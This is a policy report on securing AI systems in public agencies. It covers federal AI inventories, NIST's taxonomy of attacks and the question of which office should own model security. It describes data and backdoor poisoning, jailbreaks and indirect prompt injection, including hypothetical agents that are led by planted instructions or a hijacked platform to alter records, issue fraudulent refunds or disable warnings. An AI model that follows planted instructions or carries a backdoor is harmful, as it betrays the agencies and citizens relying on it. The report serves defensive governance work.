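# Securing AI systems in public agencies: the threats, and who should be responsible

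## AI in public agencies and the ways it can be attacked

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraud, sort cases, recognise images, answer citizens' questions and help staff search and write. Each system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit example data. Predictive models give a case a label or a score, while generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, produce text, images or code.

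AI security means protecting an AI system's data, model and operation against deliberate attack. Using AI to defend a computer network is a different activity, though agencies do both. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) mentions that the US Department of Veterans Affairs declares among its uses a tool that detects anomalous behaviour and responds automatically. Running that tool is network defence, and AI security includes stopping an intruder from fooling it.

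### The scale of use

The fullest public figures come from the United States, where a 2022 law requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 571 uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI at those agencies rose from 32 to 282 over the same year, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

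In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, completed a newer inventory, which lists 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies. Government Executive reports growth of 105%, from 1,757 the year before, while the think tank Brookings reports 69%. Other percentages in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) imply a 2024 total of about 2,130, so the two growth rates are probably based on different versions of the 2024 count.

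The total doesn't show how many systems are running, because it includes plans, pilots and systems that agencies have already switched off. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 as deployed or piloted. Some of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had changed its reporting and had not greatly changed its use of AI.

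In other places the inventory undercounts. It leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense. Defense officials reported 378 uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that October. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies declare off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, without an entry for each use. This is a large omission because an ordinary civil servant is most likely to encounter AI as a commercial chatbot. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given one to at least 10,000 employees.

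### Three typical systems

A benefits agency might build a fraud classifier by training a model on several years of its own claims, which investigators have marked as honest or fraudulent. The model then scores new claims, and staff look into those with high scores.

With a purchased assistant, the agency instead rents a language model from a supplier and connects it to staff documents. When an employee asks a question, the software searches those documents, gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, and returns the model's answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a common office assistant, appear in 102 of the uses in the federal inventory.

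An AI agent also acts through other software. Given a citizen's letter, it might look up the file, change the address and close the case. The model's output selects an action, the result goes back into the model as input, and this repeats until the task is done. GAO found agentic AI among the defence uses it examined. The record-changing agent, like the fraud classifier, is a hypothetical example.

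### The life of a fraud classifier

Federal inventory rules divide a system's life into five stages: initiation, acquisition or development, implementation and assessment, operation and maintenance, and retirement. It helps to divide the fraud classifier's life into smaller steps, because an attacker can reach something different at each one.

During data collection, the agency gathers old claims and their outcomes. Claimants wrote much of this material, so a fraud ring can add records to a future training set by filing claims. The ring normally can't choose the labels, because investigators assign them. An intruder or a corrupt employee with access to the case database could also change the labels.

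To train a model, data scientists run code over a copy of the data. Attackers can target this copy as well as the original, and they can also target the training code and the outside software libraries it uses. If a contractor does the training, the contractor's computers are targets too. If the team starts from a downloaded model, the maker of that model has already had a chance to tamper with it.

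*Testing and deployment.* The team tests the model's accuracy on cases held back from training, and an official decides whether to deploy it. The test will usually miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because the held-back cases are unlikely to contain the trigger.

*Operation.* Anyone who files a claim now controls an input to the model. Someone who files many claims and notes which ones are investigated can slowly learn the threshold. An employee or contractor with direct access to the scoring interface can learn it much faster. A thief with access to the server can also copy the model's weights like any other file.

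An agency that uses a model to detect fraud retrains it as fraud changes. Fraudulent claims that the old model missed may be labeled as honest in the new training data unless someone has investigated them. An attacker who evades the current model can therefore also corrupt the data used to train the next one. An attacker who gains control of the update process can replace the model's weights directly.

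When an agency retires a model, copies of the weights, training data and logs often remain in backups. Neural networks tend to memorise some of their training data, so an attacker who obtains the old weights could still extract facts about claimants. The attacker could also practise on the old model, since an attack that works on one model may also work on its successor.

The supplier does most of the collection and training for the purchased assistant, where the agency cannot observe it. The agency decides which documents the assistant can read and who may ask it questions. It also decides which records the agent may change.

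### What an attack can damage

Security specialists sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all of them apply to models with some adjustment.

Confidentiality covers the training data, the model's weights and design, and any documents the model reads while it works. A model's answers can disclose what it learned from, even if the database is locked. Integrity means that the model does the job its owner intended. A fraud classifier that approves one fraud ring's claims has lost its integrity, even if its overall accuracy has hardly changed. Availability means that users get timely and reliable output. An attacker can disrupt it by flooding the service, as with any website, or by corrupting the training data so badly that the model becomes useless.

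The standard vocabulary for attacks on models comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that writes technical standards. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three headings, but with "privacy" where most security staff would say "confidentiality". For generative models it adds a fourth, misuse, which covers attacks that get round the owner's limits on what the model may produce.

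### The classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows. They distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and may only be able to send queries and see the answers. The table lists the main classes.

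| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must control | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or changes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants | Part of the training data | Integrity, availability |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger later sets off | Part of the training data, and later an input that carries the trigger | Integrity |
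| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself, for example by publishing a pre-trained model with a hidden flaw | The model's weights | Integrity, availability |
| Evasion | Submits an adversarial example: an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gives the wrong output | The input | Integrity |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model consume far more time and power | Queries | Availability |
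| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Data reconstruction and extraction | Recovers the contents of training records | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Property inference | Learns a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of people with a sensitive trait | Queries | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Copies the model's behaviour or parameters by querying it | Queries | Confidentiality |
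| Direct prompting attack | As the user, types instructions that override the developer's; a "jailbreak" is one aimed at forbidden output | Queries | Any of the three, and misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read while serving someone else | A source the model reads | Any of the three, and misuse |

The last two rows cover generative models. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence planted in a shared document could therefore make the purchased assistant leak information from another document, or make the agent change a record.

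NIST's taxonomy leaves out attacks on the ordinary computers around the model, which Vassilev and colleagues assign to traditional cybersecurity. In an agency, these are harder to separate from attacks on the model itself. A thief who copies the weights from a badly protected server gets a better copy than model extraction would give, and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Defences against attacks on the model itself are less settled than defences in cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and engineers mostly adopt a defence because it has worked so far.

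### What is different about a public agency

Companies face all of these attacks too, but a customer who distrusts a company can usually go elsewhere, while a taxpayer or benefit claimant has to hand over their data. These people can be harmed even without a break-in. The US Census Bureau studied whether someone could rebuild individual census records from published statistics, and because of the results it adopted differential privacy for its 2020 release. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from published results, and a smaller value of its main parameter, ε, means stronger protection. The bureau used 19.61, which Vassilev and colleagues cite as an example of the large values that organisations choose in practice to keep their data useful.

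Agencies also make decisions with legal force. OMB labels AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. The inventory contains 445 such uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. The true number of consequential systems is likely higher. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, often arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that this test is extremely narrow. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the safeguard information that OMB requires.

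Foreign states have more reason to attack an agency than a shop, because the agency holds records on whole populations and its decisions carry the authority of the government. GAO reports that US adversaries are investing heavily in AI. That is evidence of growing capability, but only weak evidence about whether any state has yet attacked an agency's model.

Finally, agencies buy much of their AI. Only about 1,600 entries in the 2025 inventory identify who developed the system. Contractors were involved in developing around 63% of those systems, and 72% of those in full deployment. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) is the memorandum that governs civilian agencies' use of AI. When an agency cannot see a high-impact system's code, model or data, the memorandum directs it to query the system and observe the outputs, or to give the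 vendor test data and ask for the results. An agency that queries the system is examining it much as a black-box attacker would.

### Who does what

In a US federal agency, the chief information officer (CIO) is in charge of all information technology (IT). The chief information security officer (CISO) usually reports to the CIO and leads the general security office, which secures all of the agency's IT. Each system has a system owner, an official responsible for it from purchase or development to retirement, although NIST's *RMF Resources for New System Owners* leaves the exact duties to each organisation.

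Before a system goes live, it needs an authorisation to operate, which is an official's formal decision to accept its security risk and let it run. NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024) sets out the process in seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorise, and monitor. A security control is a specific safeguard, such as an access limit or a log, that an auditor can check. The system owner normally compiles the assessment results into a package, which the authorising official reads before deciding. NIST treats this decision as a judgement about risk, so the official may approve a system with known weaknesses if the risk seems tolerable.

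The chief AI officer is a newer post. In April 2025 OMB gave every agency 60 days to appoint or keep one, and allowed agency heads to pick an existing official, such as the CIO, with significant expertise in AI. The officer promotes the use of AI, maintains the inventory, tracks high-impact uses and can waive some of the safeguards for them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB does not explicitly list defending models against attack among their duties. Security is covered mainly by the AI governance board that each large agency must convene, which includes the cybersecurity office and has the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and by a duty to monitor high-impact systems for performance and security problems.

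A high-impact fraud classifier needs two sign-offs on risk. The authorising official accepts the security risk of the whole information system. Under OMB's memorandum, someone must also sign an impact assessment of the AI function, after a review by a colleague who did not help build it, and OMB wants agencies to assign that authority at the lowest appropriate level. The two signatories may be different people in different offices, and the memorandum does not specify which of them is responsible for a poisoned training set.

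## The case for giving AI security to the general IT security office

When an agency adopts a fraud classifier or a chatbot, its general security office already protects the servers, staff accounts and network that the new system will use. Some people think that office should protect the models too. They accept that attackers can poison or trick a model, but argue that an attacker will usually find an easier way in, such as a stolen password, an unpatched component or an account with too many permissions, and that the office already knows how to close those routes.

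### AI as software

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps US civilian agencies defend their networks, published an early statement of the argument in an August 2023 blog post by Lai, its AI security lead, and Spring, a senior technical adviser. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* called AI "a type of software system" and urged its makers to start with existing security practices.

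Lai and Spring's main point is that an attacker who wants a model to give a wrong answer can craft an adversarial example, but can also get the same result by breaking into the computer the model runs on, which attackers have practised for decades. They conclude that weaknesses peculiar to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. A ring trying to fool the fraud classifier could spend months learning what kind of claim gets a low score, or it could steal an investigator's password and mark its own claims as honest. The agency can prevent the password theft without knowing anything about machine learning.

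They also list routine work that AI engineers had neglected. Known flaws in AI products should get public reference numbers, as other software flaws do, and a product's list of components should include its models and their data. Software that opens model files should stop those files from running hidden code.

According to OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023), the post was part of a wider CISA campaign to make companies build security into their products from the start. It was therefore aimed at manufacturers and does not discuss which agency office should do the work. CISA evidently saw no contradiction between treating AI as software and having an AI security lead.

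NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* applies similar reasoning to organisations that use AI. It describes AI security as "closely intertwined" with the security of the underlying infrastructure, and says organisations can manage the risk with methods similar to those used for any software. Many already have staff and procedures for choosing security controls and checking that they work.

### Ireland's advice to public bodies

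Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre comes closer to saying who should be responsible. Its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) says AI risks should be embedded in public bodies' existing security governance, risk management and incident response "rather than managed in isolation". The assessment is written for the people who already run and secure government departments' computers: chief information officers, chief information security officers, chief technical officers and senior IT managers.

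Much of the report concerns familiar weaknesses. Attackers commonly use compromised credentials, and because AI systems often need elevated access to data, a stolen account can expose more than it otherwise would. Unpatched software can give an intruder access to training data. NCSC-IE also recommends CyberFundamentals, a general security framework, and notes that many of its controls apply to AI systems throughout their life.

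Four of the report's five invented scenarios begin with an intrusion, a software flaw or an insider's misuse of access. In one, a criminal exploits a vulnerability in the platform that runs a tax authority's AI agents, then uses the agents to issue fraudulent refunds and switch off warnings. Patching the platform promptly might have prevented this. In the fifth scenario, a department follows its consultants' advice and chooses a model biased towards a foreign state's interests, which no patch would fix. The scenarios illustrate NCSC-IE's concerns, but they are not evidence of how often attackers use each route, and the report gives no figures on that.

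The Irish advice concerns processes, so an agency could also follow it with a separate team of AI security specialists, but only if that team used the same risk register and incident plan as the rest of the agency.

### The cost of a second office

Suppose an AI agent's account starts changing hundreds of citizens' addresses one night. The cause could be a stolen password, instructions planted in a letter the agent read, or a faulty update. The general security office has the logs, the staff on call and the authority to disable the account, and it can do so before anyone knows the cause.

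Suppose the agency has given AI security to another office. The AI team sees strange outputs from the model, while the general office sees a valid account doing things it has permission to do. Each could reasonably think the other should handle the problem. NCSC-IE warns that unclear governance can leave gaps in accountability, and US agencies already split the approval of a high-impact system between a security authorisation and an AI impact assessment. A second security office would add another division of responsibility that staff could dispute.

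Agencies also need to find the AI they are supposed to secure. In GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks*, Nick Marinos, who leads GAO's work on cybersecurity and IT, said that some companies add AI tools to their software automatically, which makes the tools hard for agencies to track. An office that manages every software update has a better chance of noticing them than a unit that waits for someone to register an AI project. It could still miss some, since Marinos also said that agency officials lacked confidence in their own counts of AI uses.

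### How NIST extends its controls to AI

The most detailed attempt to put this view into practice is NIST's work on SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information system. Organisations can customise the controls, which they apply through a single organisation-wide process. NIST is now writing "control overlays" for AI. An overlay selects controls for a particular technology or situation, adapts them where necessary and adds guidance.

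NIST begins by choosing a use case, and has proposed five: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposed two examples of predictive models, one that forecasts equipment failure and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The CV screener is closer to the fraud classifier, because members of the public supply the input to both.

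Next, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls that could prevent or limit them. It assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and has put in place the standard controls, or baseline, for a moderate-impact system, so an AI overlay can concentrate on what AI adds.

The last step is tailoring. NIST can change a control's requirement, recommend values for the blanks that each organisation fills in, or expand the discussion that explains how to apply it. For vulnerability scanning, the blank is how often to scan. NIST proposes scanning when the system is deployed, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. (A pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data and trains or updates the model.)

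The outline uses 11 controls as examples. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six come from elsewhere in the catalogue. NIST expanded the discussion for all 11 and filled in a blank for one, but didn't change what any of them requires. Nearly 50 more candidates also come from the existing catalogue, including differential privacy and checks on where components came from. This is good evidence that the existing catalogue can at least describe most of what an AI system needs. But NIST calls the list incomplete and has asked whether it should add entirely new controls.

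### Least privilege for the fraud classifier

One of the 11 controls is AC-06, least privilege, which means giving each user only the access needed for the job. An agency with the moderate baseline already applies it to staff. In its AI guidance, NIST extends it to services, models and pipelines, and suggests that training, scoring and monitoring programs each have their own identity, with access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the permissions to change over the system's life.

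For the fraud classifier, an agency might arrive at something like this:

| Account | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Label the claims assigned to that person | Change other labels or open the model's weights |
| Training program | Read a fixed copy of past claims and save a candidate model | Change the case database or put a model into service |
| Scoring program | Read new claims and the approved weights, and save scores | Read the training data or change the weights |
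| Monitoring program | Read scores and logs, and send alerts | Change claims, scores or weights |
| Data scientist | Use the training copy while building a model | Change the live model, or keep using the copy after the work ends |

An attacker who takes over the scoring program can't use its account to poison the next training set or replace the model. The attacker could still copy the weights, because the program has to read them. To guard against that, the agency needs another control from the outline, which covers moving data out of the system.

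Least privilege also does not stop a fraud ring that files claims in the ordinary way, because the ring needs no account inside the agency. Nor does it stop a corrupt investigator from mislabeling the claims assigned to them. Within those limits, an access specialist could set up all the permissions in the table after a data scientist had explained how the pipeline works. NIST expects that an agency may handle the AI system's access through the same identity system it uses for everything else.

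### What NIST has finished

So far agencies have only an outline to work from. NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025 and at one stage hoped to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed no public draft and nothing newer than the outline. NIST had planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

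The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House says replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use. The project's content and the wording of earlier documents have not changed. NIST will not require organisations to use the overlays, even when they are finished.

Meanwhile, the attacks the overlays must cover are changing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft update to its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments due by 18 December. The January outline maps its controls to the 2025 edition.

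*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a more general companion document. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. The profile describes what AI changes about each outcome, and is meant to help organisations fit AI into a security programme they already have. Only one of its three parts is about AI security in the sense used here. The others cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

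The profile is also a draft. NIST published it in December 2025, and according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025), a fuller public draft was due early in 2026. NIST received more than 1,400 comments and held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

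### What the view predicts

If the general IT security office is the right place for AI security, known controls should prevent most incidents involving AI. Investigators who trace an attack back to its start should usually find a stolen credential, a missing patch or an excessive permission. Attacks count against this view if they succeeded through the training data or the model's inputs even though the agency's credentials were secure, its patches current and its permissions properly limited.

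Incident records will probably make the case for the general IT security office seem stronger than it is. Security offices have long experience of detecting break-ins, but a poisoned fraud classifier may just approve some claims it should have flagged. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to identify and verify than those of other computer systems. A shortage of reported attacks on models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and laboratory results on what attackers could do also matter.

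If this view is right, a generalist security analyst should also be able, after some training, to apply an overlay to a new model, recognise when an alert needs a data scientist and run the response. If agencies find that only people with years of machine-learning experience can do this, then the general office has authority over work it can't do. NCSC-IE's small survey of Irish public bodies suggests that the necessary skills are scarce, though that doesn't show that staff can't learn them.

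### Compliance without understanding

The main objection is that staff can mark a control as complete without being able to judge how a model behaves. For example, under the outline's control on quality metrics, an organisation should not deploy a model until it meets standards the organisation has set. A security officer who knows little about machine learning might choose overall accuracy as the standard for the fraud classifier. A model with a backdoor could easily meet that standard, and the auditor would find the control documented with a written standard, a test result and a signature.

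Monitoring has the same problem. NIST wants automated tools to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, but the outline doesn't explain how a tool would distinguish a claim written to fool the model from an unusual honest one. An auditor can confirm that the tool is running and that alerts reach the right people, but whether it would catch a real attack depends on the model and the data.

Similar doubts came up in the comments on the Cyber AI Profile. The draft used the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever its writers had found nothing specific to AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives encryption as an example, since encrypting stored weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that language models bring risks that "exceed standard controls", including prompt attacks and risks from training data. NIST now prefers to write that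 it identified no AI-specific considerations for the security programme. Under its preferred definition, this wording still means that the existing programme is sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk. According to the essay, stakeholders have consistently felt strongly that NIST should build on existing practice rather than create something new for AI.

Defenders of the general office can reply that security offices already oversee systems their own staff couldn't build or fully test. A CISO doesn't need to be a cryptographer to require approved encryption, and can hire outsiders to attack a system and report what they find. NIST proposes penetration testing as one of the controls for the AI overlay. In this view, the office's job is to insist on competent evidence and act on it, and it can borrow a data scientist to help interpret the results.

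They can also point to controls that work even when nobody understands the model. If an agent has no permission to close a case, a planted instruction cannot make it close one. Specialists can't guarantee a model's behaviour either, because the widely used learning algorithms have no proofs of security.

The reply is convincing for access limits but less convincing for tests of the model itself. Approved encryption is backed by public standards and decades of analysis, so a CISO can rely on it without redoing the mathematics. No test for a poisoned fraud classifier is as well established. Someone has to decide which test to run and whether a good result means anything, and a CISO who can't do that will also find it hard to judge a consultant who can. Lai and Spring themselves accept that some AI-specific problems remain after ordinary security is in place. If the general office has to employ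 someone who understands those problems, the two sides still disagree only about whether that person should work for the CISO and how much independent authority they should have.

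## The case for a specialist AI security unit, in one agency or shared by many

Supporters of a specialist unit want a team whose main job is AI security, with its own staff, budget and written duties. A general security office can borrow a data scientist when it needs one, but supporters doubt that its staff will reliably notice the need.

Suppose a fraud ring bribes an employee of the contractor that trains the benefits agency's classifier, and the finished model contains a backdoor. The agency has patched its servers and restricted every account. Whenever the model starts, a program computes a short code from the file of weights and compares it with the code recorded at approval. The codes match because the backdoor was already in the file when an official approved it. The accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor either. The agency pays the ring's claims even though its general security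 office has met its own standards.

### Skill, attention and accountability

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, explain why this kind of tampering is hard to detect. Security tools can flag a change to a program's code, but poisoned training data changes what the model learns and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. Testing only the model's answers (black-box testing) can reveal crude problems, such as a consistent political bias, but will probably miss some of the tampering. White-box testers also examine the model's weights and can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses. They need access to the model file and a knowledge of machine learning that ordinary security training doesn't usually cover.

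They describe a similar gap in red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission. Ordinary red teams are good at breaking into computers but usually lack expertise in attacks on machine learning. Machine-learning specialists understand the model's weaknesses but may not know how a foreign intelligence service operates.

A specialist could still miss the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences against tampering, including white-box methods, significantly underdeveloped. The case for specialists therefore depends on them being more likely than a generalist to find it, and on them understanding that a clean test result proves little.

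Even an office with the right skills might not use them. A CISO with hundreds of unpatched servers and a phishing attack under way will reasonably deal with those first. A poisoned classifier raises no alarm, and the people whose false claims it approves don't complain, so the office could postpone testing the model for years without noticing any harm. This argument about incentives would be stronger with figures on how security offices spend their time.

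A named unit also gives the head of the agency, or a legislature, someone to question. The *CISA Securing AI Task Force Act*, a 2024 bill in the US Congress, would have created an AI task force inside CISA and required it to report to two congressional committees every six months, according to the text in AGORA. Its duties would have included making CISA's own AI inventory accurate and checking that the data in its AI systems was reliable. Without a unit like this, a CISO can truthfully report that the agency's security is improving without saying whether anyone has tested the fraud classifier.

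### One unit per agency, or one for many

In one version of the proposal, each large agency has its own unit. The benefits agency might hire five people to work alongside its investigators and data scientists. They would learn what honest claims look like at different times of year, which would help them tell an odd claim from a hostile one. They could retest the classifier whenever the agency retrains it, and the agency's head could authorize them to delay a release.

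In the shared version, a central unit serves many agencies. It develops tests, advises on new systems and passes on warnings, while each agency remains responsible for its own systems and decides whether to run them. A central unit can afford a few people with rare skills and keep them busy. It can also see patterns across agencies. If every agency that uses Microsoft's Copilot tests it separately, they will repeat much of each other's work. An agency that discovers a planted instruction can make Copilot leak documents may not think to tell the others.

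The fraud classifier seems better suited to a unit within one agency, because its weaknesses depend on that agency's data, while the purchased assistant suits a shared unit. A large government could reasonably have both, with small teams in the agencies that build their own models and a central unit for the systems that many agencies buy.

The United States already has a shared group for testing AI models, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce studies the models' national security capabilities and risks, which is a different job from checking a benefits agency's classifier for tampering.

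### NSA's AI Security Center

The most prominent specialist unit is the AI Security Center at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's director at the time, announced the center in September 2023 to bring together the agency's existing work on AI security. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that an NSA study had recommended more focus on the subject because adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in US and allied AI systems.

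NSA's decision that AI needed its own team is fairly good evidence for the specialist view, because NSA already has a large cybersecurity staff. But the study was NSA's own, and agencies seldom conclude that they should do less about a problem in their field.

Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". Data poisoning makes a model learn the wrong thing, adversarial examples and prompt injection make it do the wrong thing, and extraction attacks make it reveal what it should keep secret. He tasked the centre with drawing on foreign intelligence and contributing to good practice, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. NSA has since renamed the centre to match the new federal term for AI. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* lists much the same aims, including finding and countering vulnerabilities and working with industry.

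Nakasone said he placed the centre inside NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The Collaboration Center also offers military contractors threat intelligence, automated penetration tests and a service that blocks malicious web domains. NSA describes protecting AI systems as an extension of the secure software practices it already follows. The centre's specialists therefore have their own name and duties but work within a general cybersecurity organisation, for reasons that Lai and Spring could accept.

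The centre advises only the managers of national security systems, which are mainly military, intelligence and classified systems, and the companies that supply the military. It does not advise a benefits agency that runs a fraud classifier, although the agency can read whatever the centre publishes openly. HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* reports that in May 2025 the centre released joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems.

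It is hard to judge from outside how well the centre works. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference in 2024 that it was valuable for protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly. Clark, in *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, quotes him as saying it was "paying dividends". Haugh was in charge of the centre, so his praise is weak evidence of its effect.

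### The centre's duties in law

At first the centre existed only because NSA's director wanted it. Congress then put it into law, and AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* reproduces the provision. The centre must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence". The law defines this as techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine that system or an adjacent one. The centre must also promote secure adoption of AI, and the director can give it other functions.

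The director may close the centre after its first three years, but must send the congressional intelligence committees a report six months beforehand explaining the reasons and covering the centre's effectiveness. By contrast, the head of a general security office could quickly move the office's only AI specialist to other work without telling anyone.

The defence law of December 2025 also requires NSA to write guidance on defending AI technologies against theft by hostile states, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The guidance must identify the weaknesses of advanced AI, particularly those unique to it, and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary catch up or sabotage a system. It must also identify ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The section sets no deadline and does not oblige any agency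 to follow the guidance. NSA can publish it in classified or unclassified form, but civilian staff without clearances could not use a classified version.

In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed two larger roles for the centre in S. 4615, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Under section 704, the centre would run a test-bed, a secure environment where researchers could study AI security and, if a company agreed, test its model before release. The centre would subsidise private and academic researchers, while other federal agencies would pay the cost of their use.

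Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence about threats to AI systems, which could include attempts to steal a model's capabilities or sabotage its training data. The intelligence would go to people and companies that develop or run AI for the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department. They could not pass it to anyone else outside the intelligence community without NSA's permission. A supplier that learned of an attack on its model might therefore be unable to warn a benefits agency that used the same model. The bill also bars the pilot from setting standards or best practices.

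The committee recommended the bill that August in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), and ExecutiveGov reported that the House intelligence committee had approved its own version. Neither had become law by early December. Congress passed the centre's two earlier provisions as parts of the annual defence law, and may do so again. The House text of 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains an Intelligence Authorization Act as one of its nine divisions. The Senate released its version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The test-bed and the pilot will take effect only if they are in the text that both chambers pass.

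The centre's legal role is mainly to advise, and the bill would add testing for agencies that chose to pay. Neither the existing provisions nor the two proposed ones would let the centre inspect a civilian agency's model on its own initiative or stop the agency from using it.

### Government-led red teams

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to test the companies that make advanced models. They divide an attack on a model into two phases, gaining access to the company's computers and corrupting the model, though an attacker who poisons public data can skip the first. Because few people are expert in both phases, they propose separate exercises. Intelligence agency teams would try to reach the training data and computers, while specialist security firms would start with access and try to corrupt a model.

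In the early rounds, the firms would have full access to the systems and know the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one, to find the minimum defences that let a company detect and block the attack. The firms would work on replicas, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year, and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for companies that make advanced models and have large federal contracts.

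Banerjee and Aarne's precedent is a 1997 military exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA red team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. The exercise is a good example of a red team persuading a government to act, but it is weaker evidence that red teams can find a well-hidden backdoor. They admit that they don't know how to test for poisoning in the earliest stage of training, because later training may remove its effects, and they are unsure whether replicas are realistic enough.

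Agencies would benefit mainly through the models they buy. The exercises would not cover a fraud classifier that an agency built itself. The plan is to keep the results classified and share anonymised lessons among the participating companies, so an agency that relied on one of the models would need another way to learn what the testers had found.

### Sharing warnings about attacks

Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where organisations exchange warnings about attacks. In 2025 the White House called for one on AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026 the plan was still a draft memo with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had.

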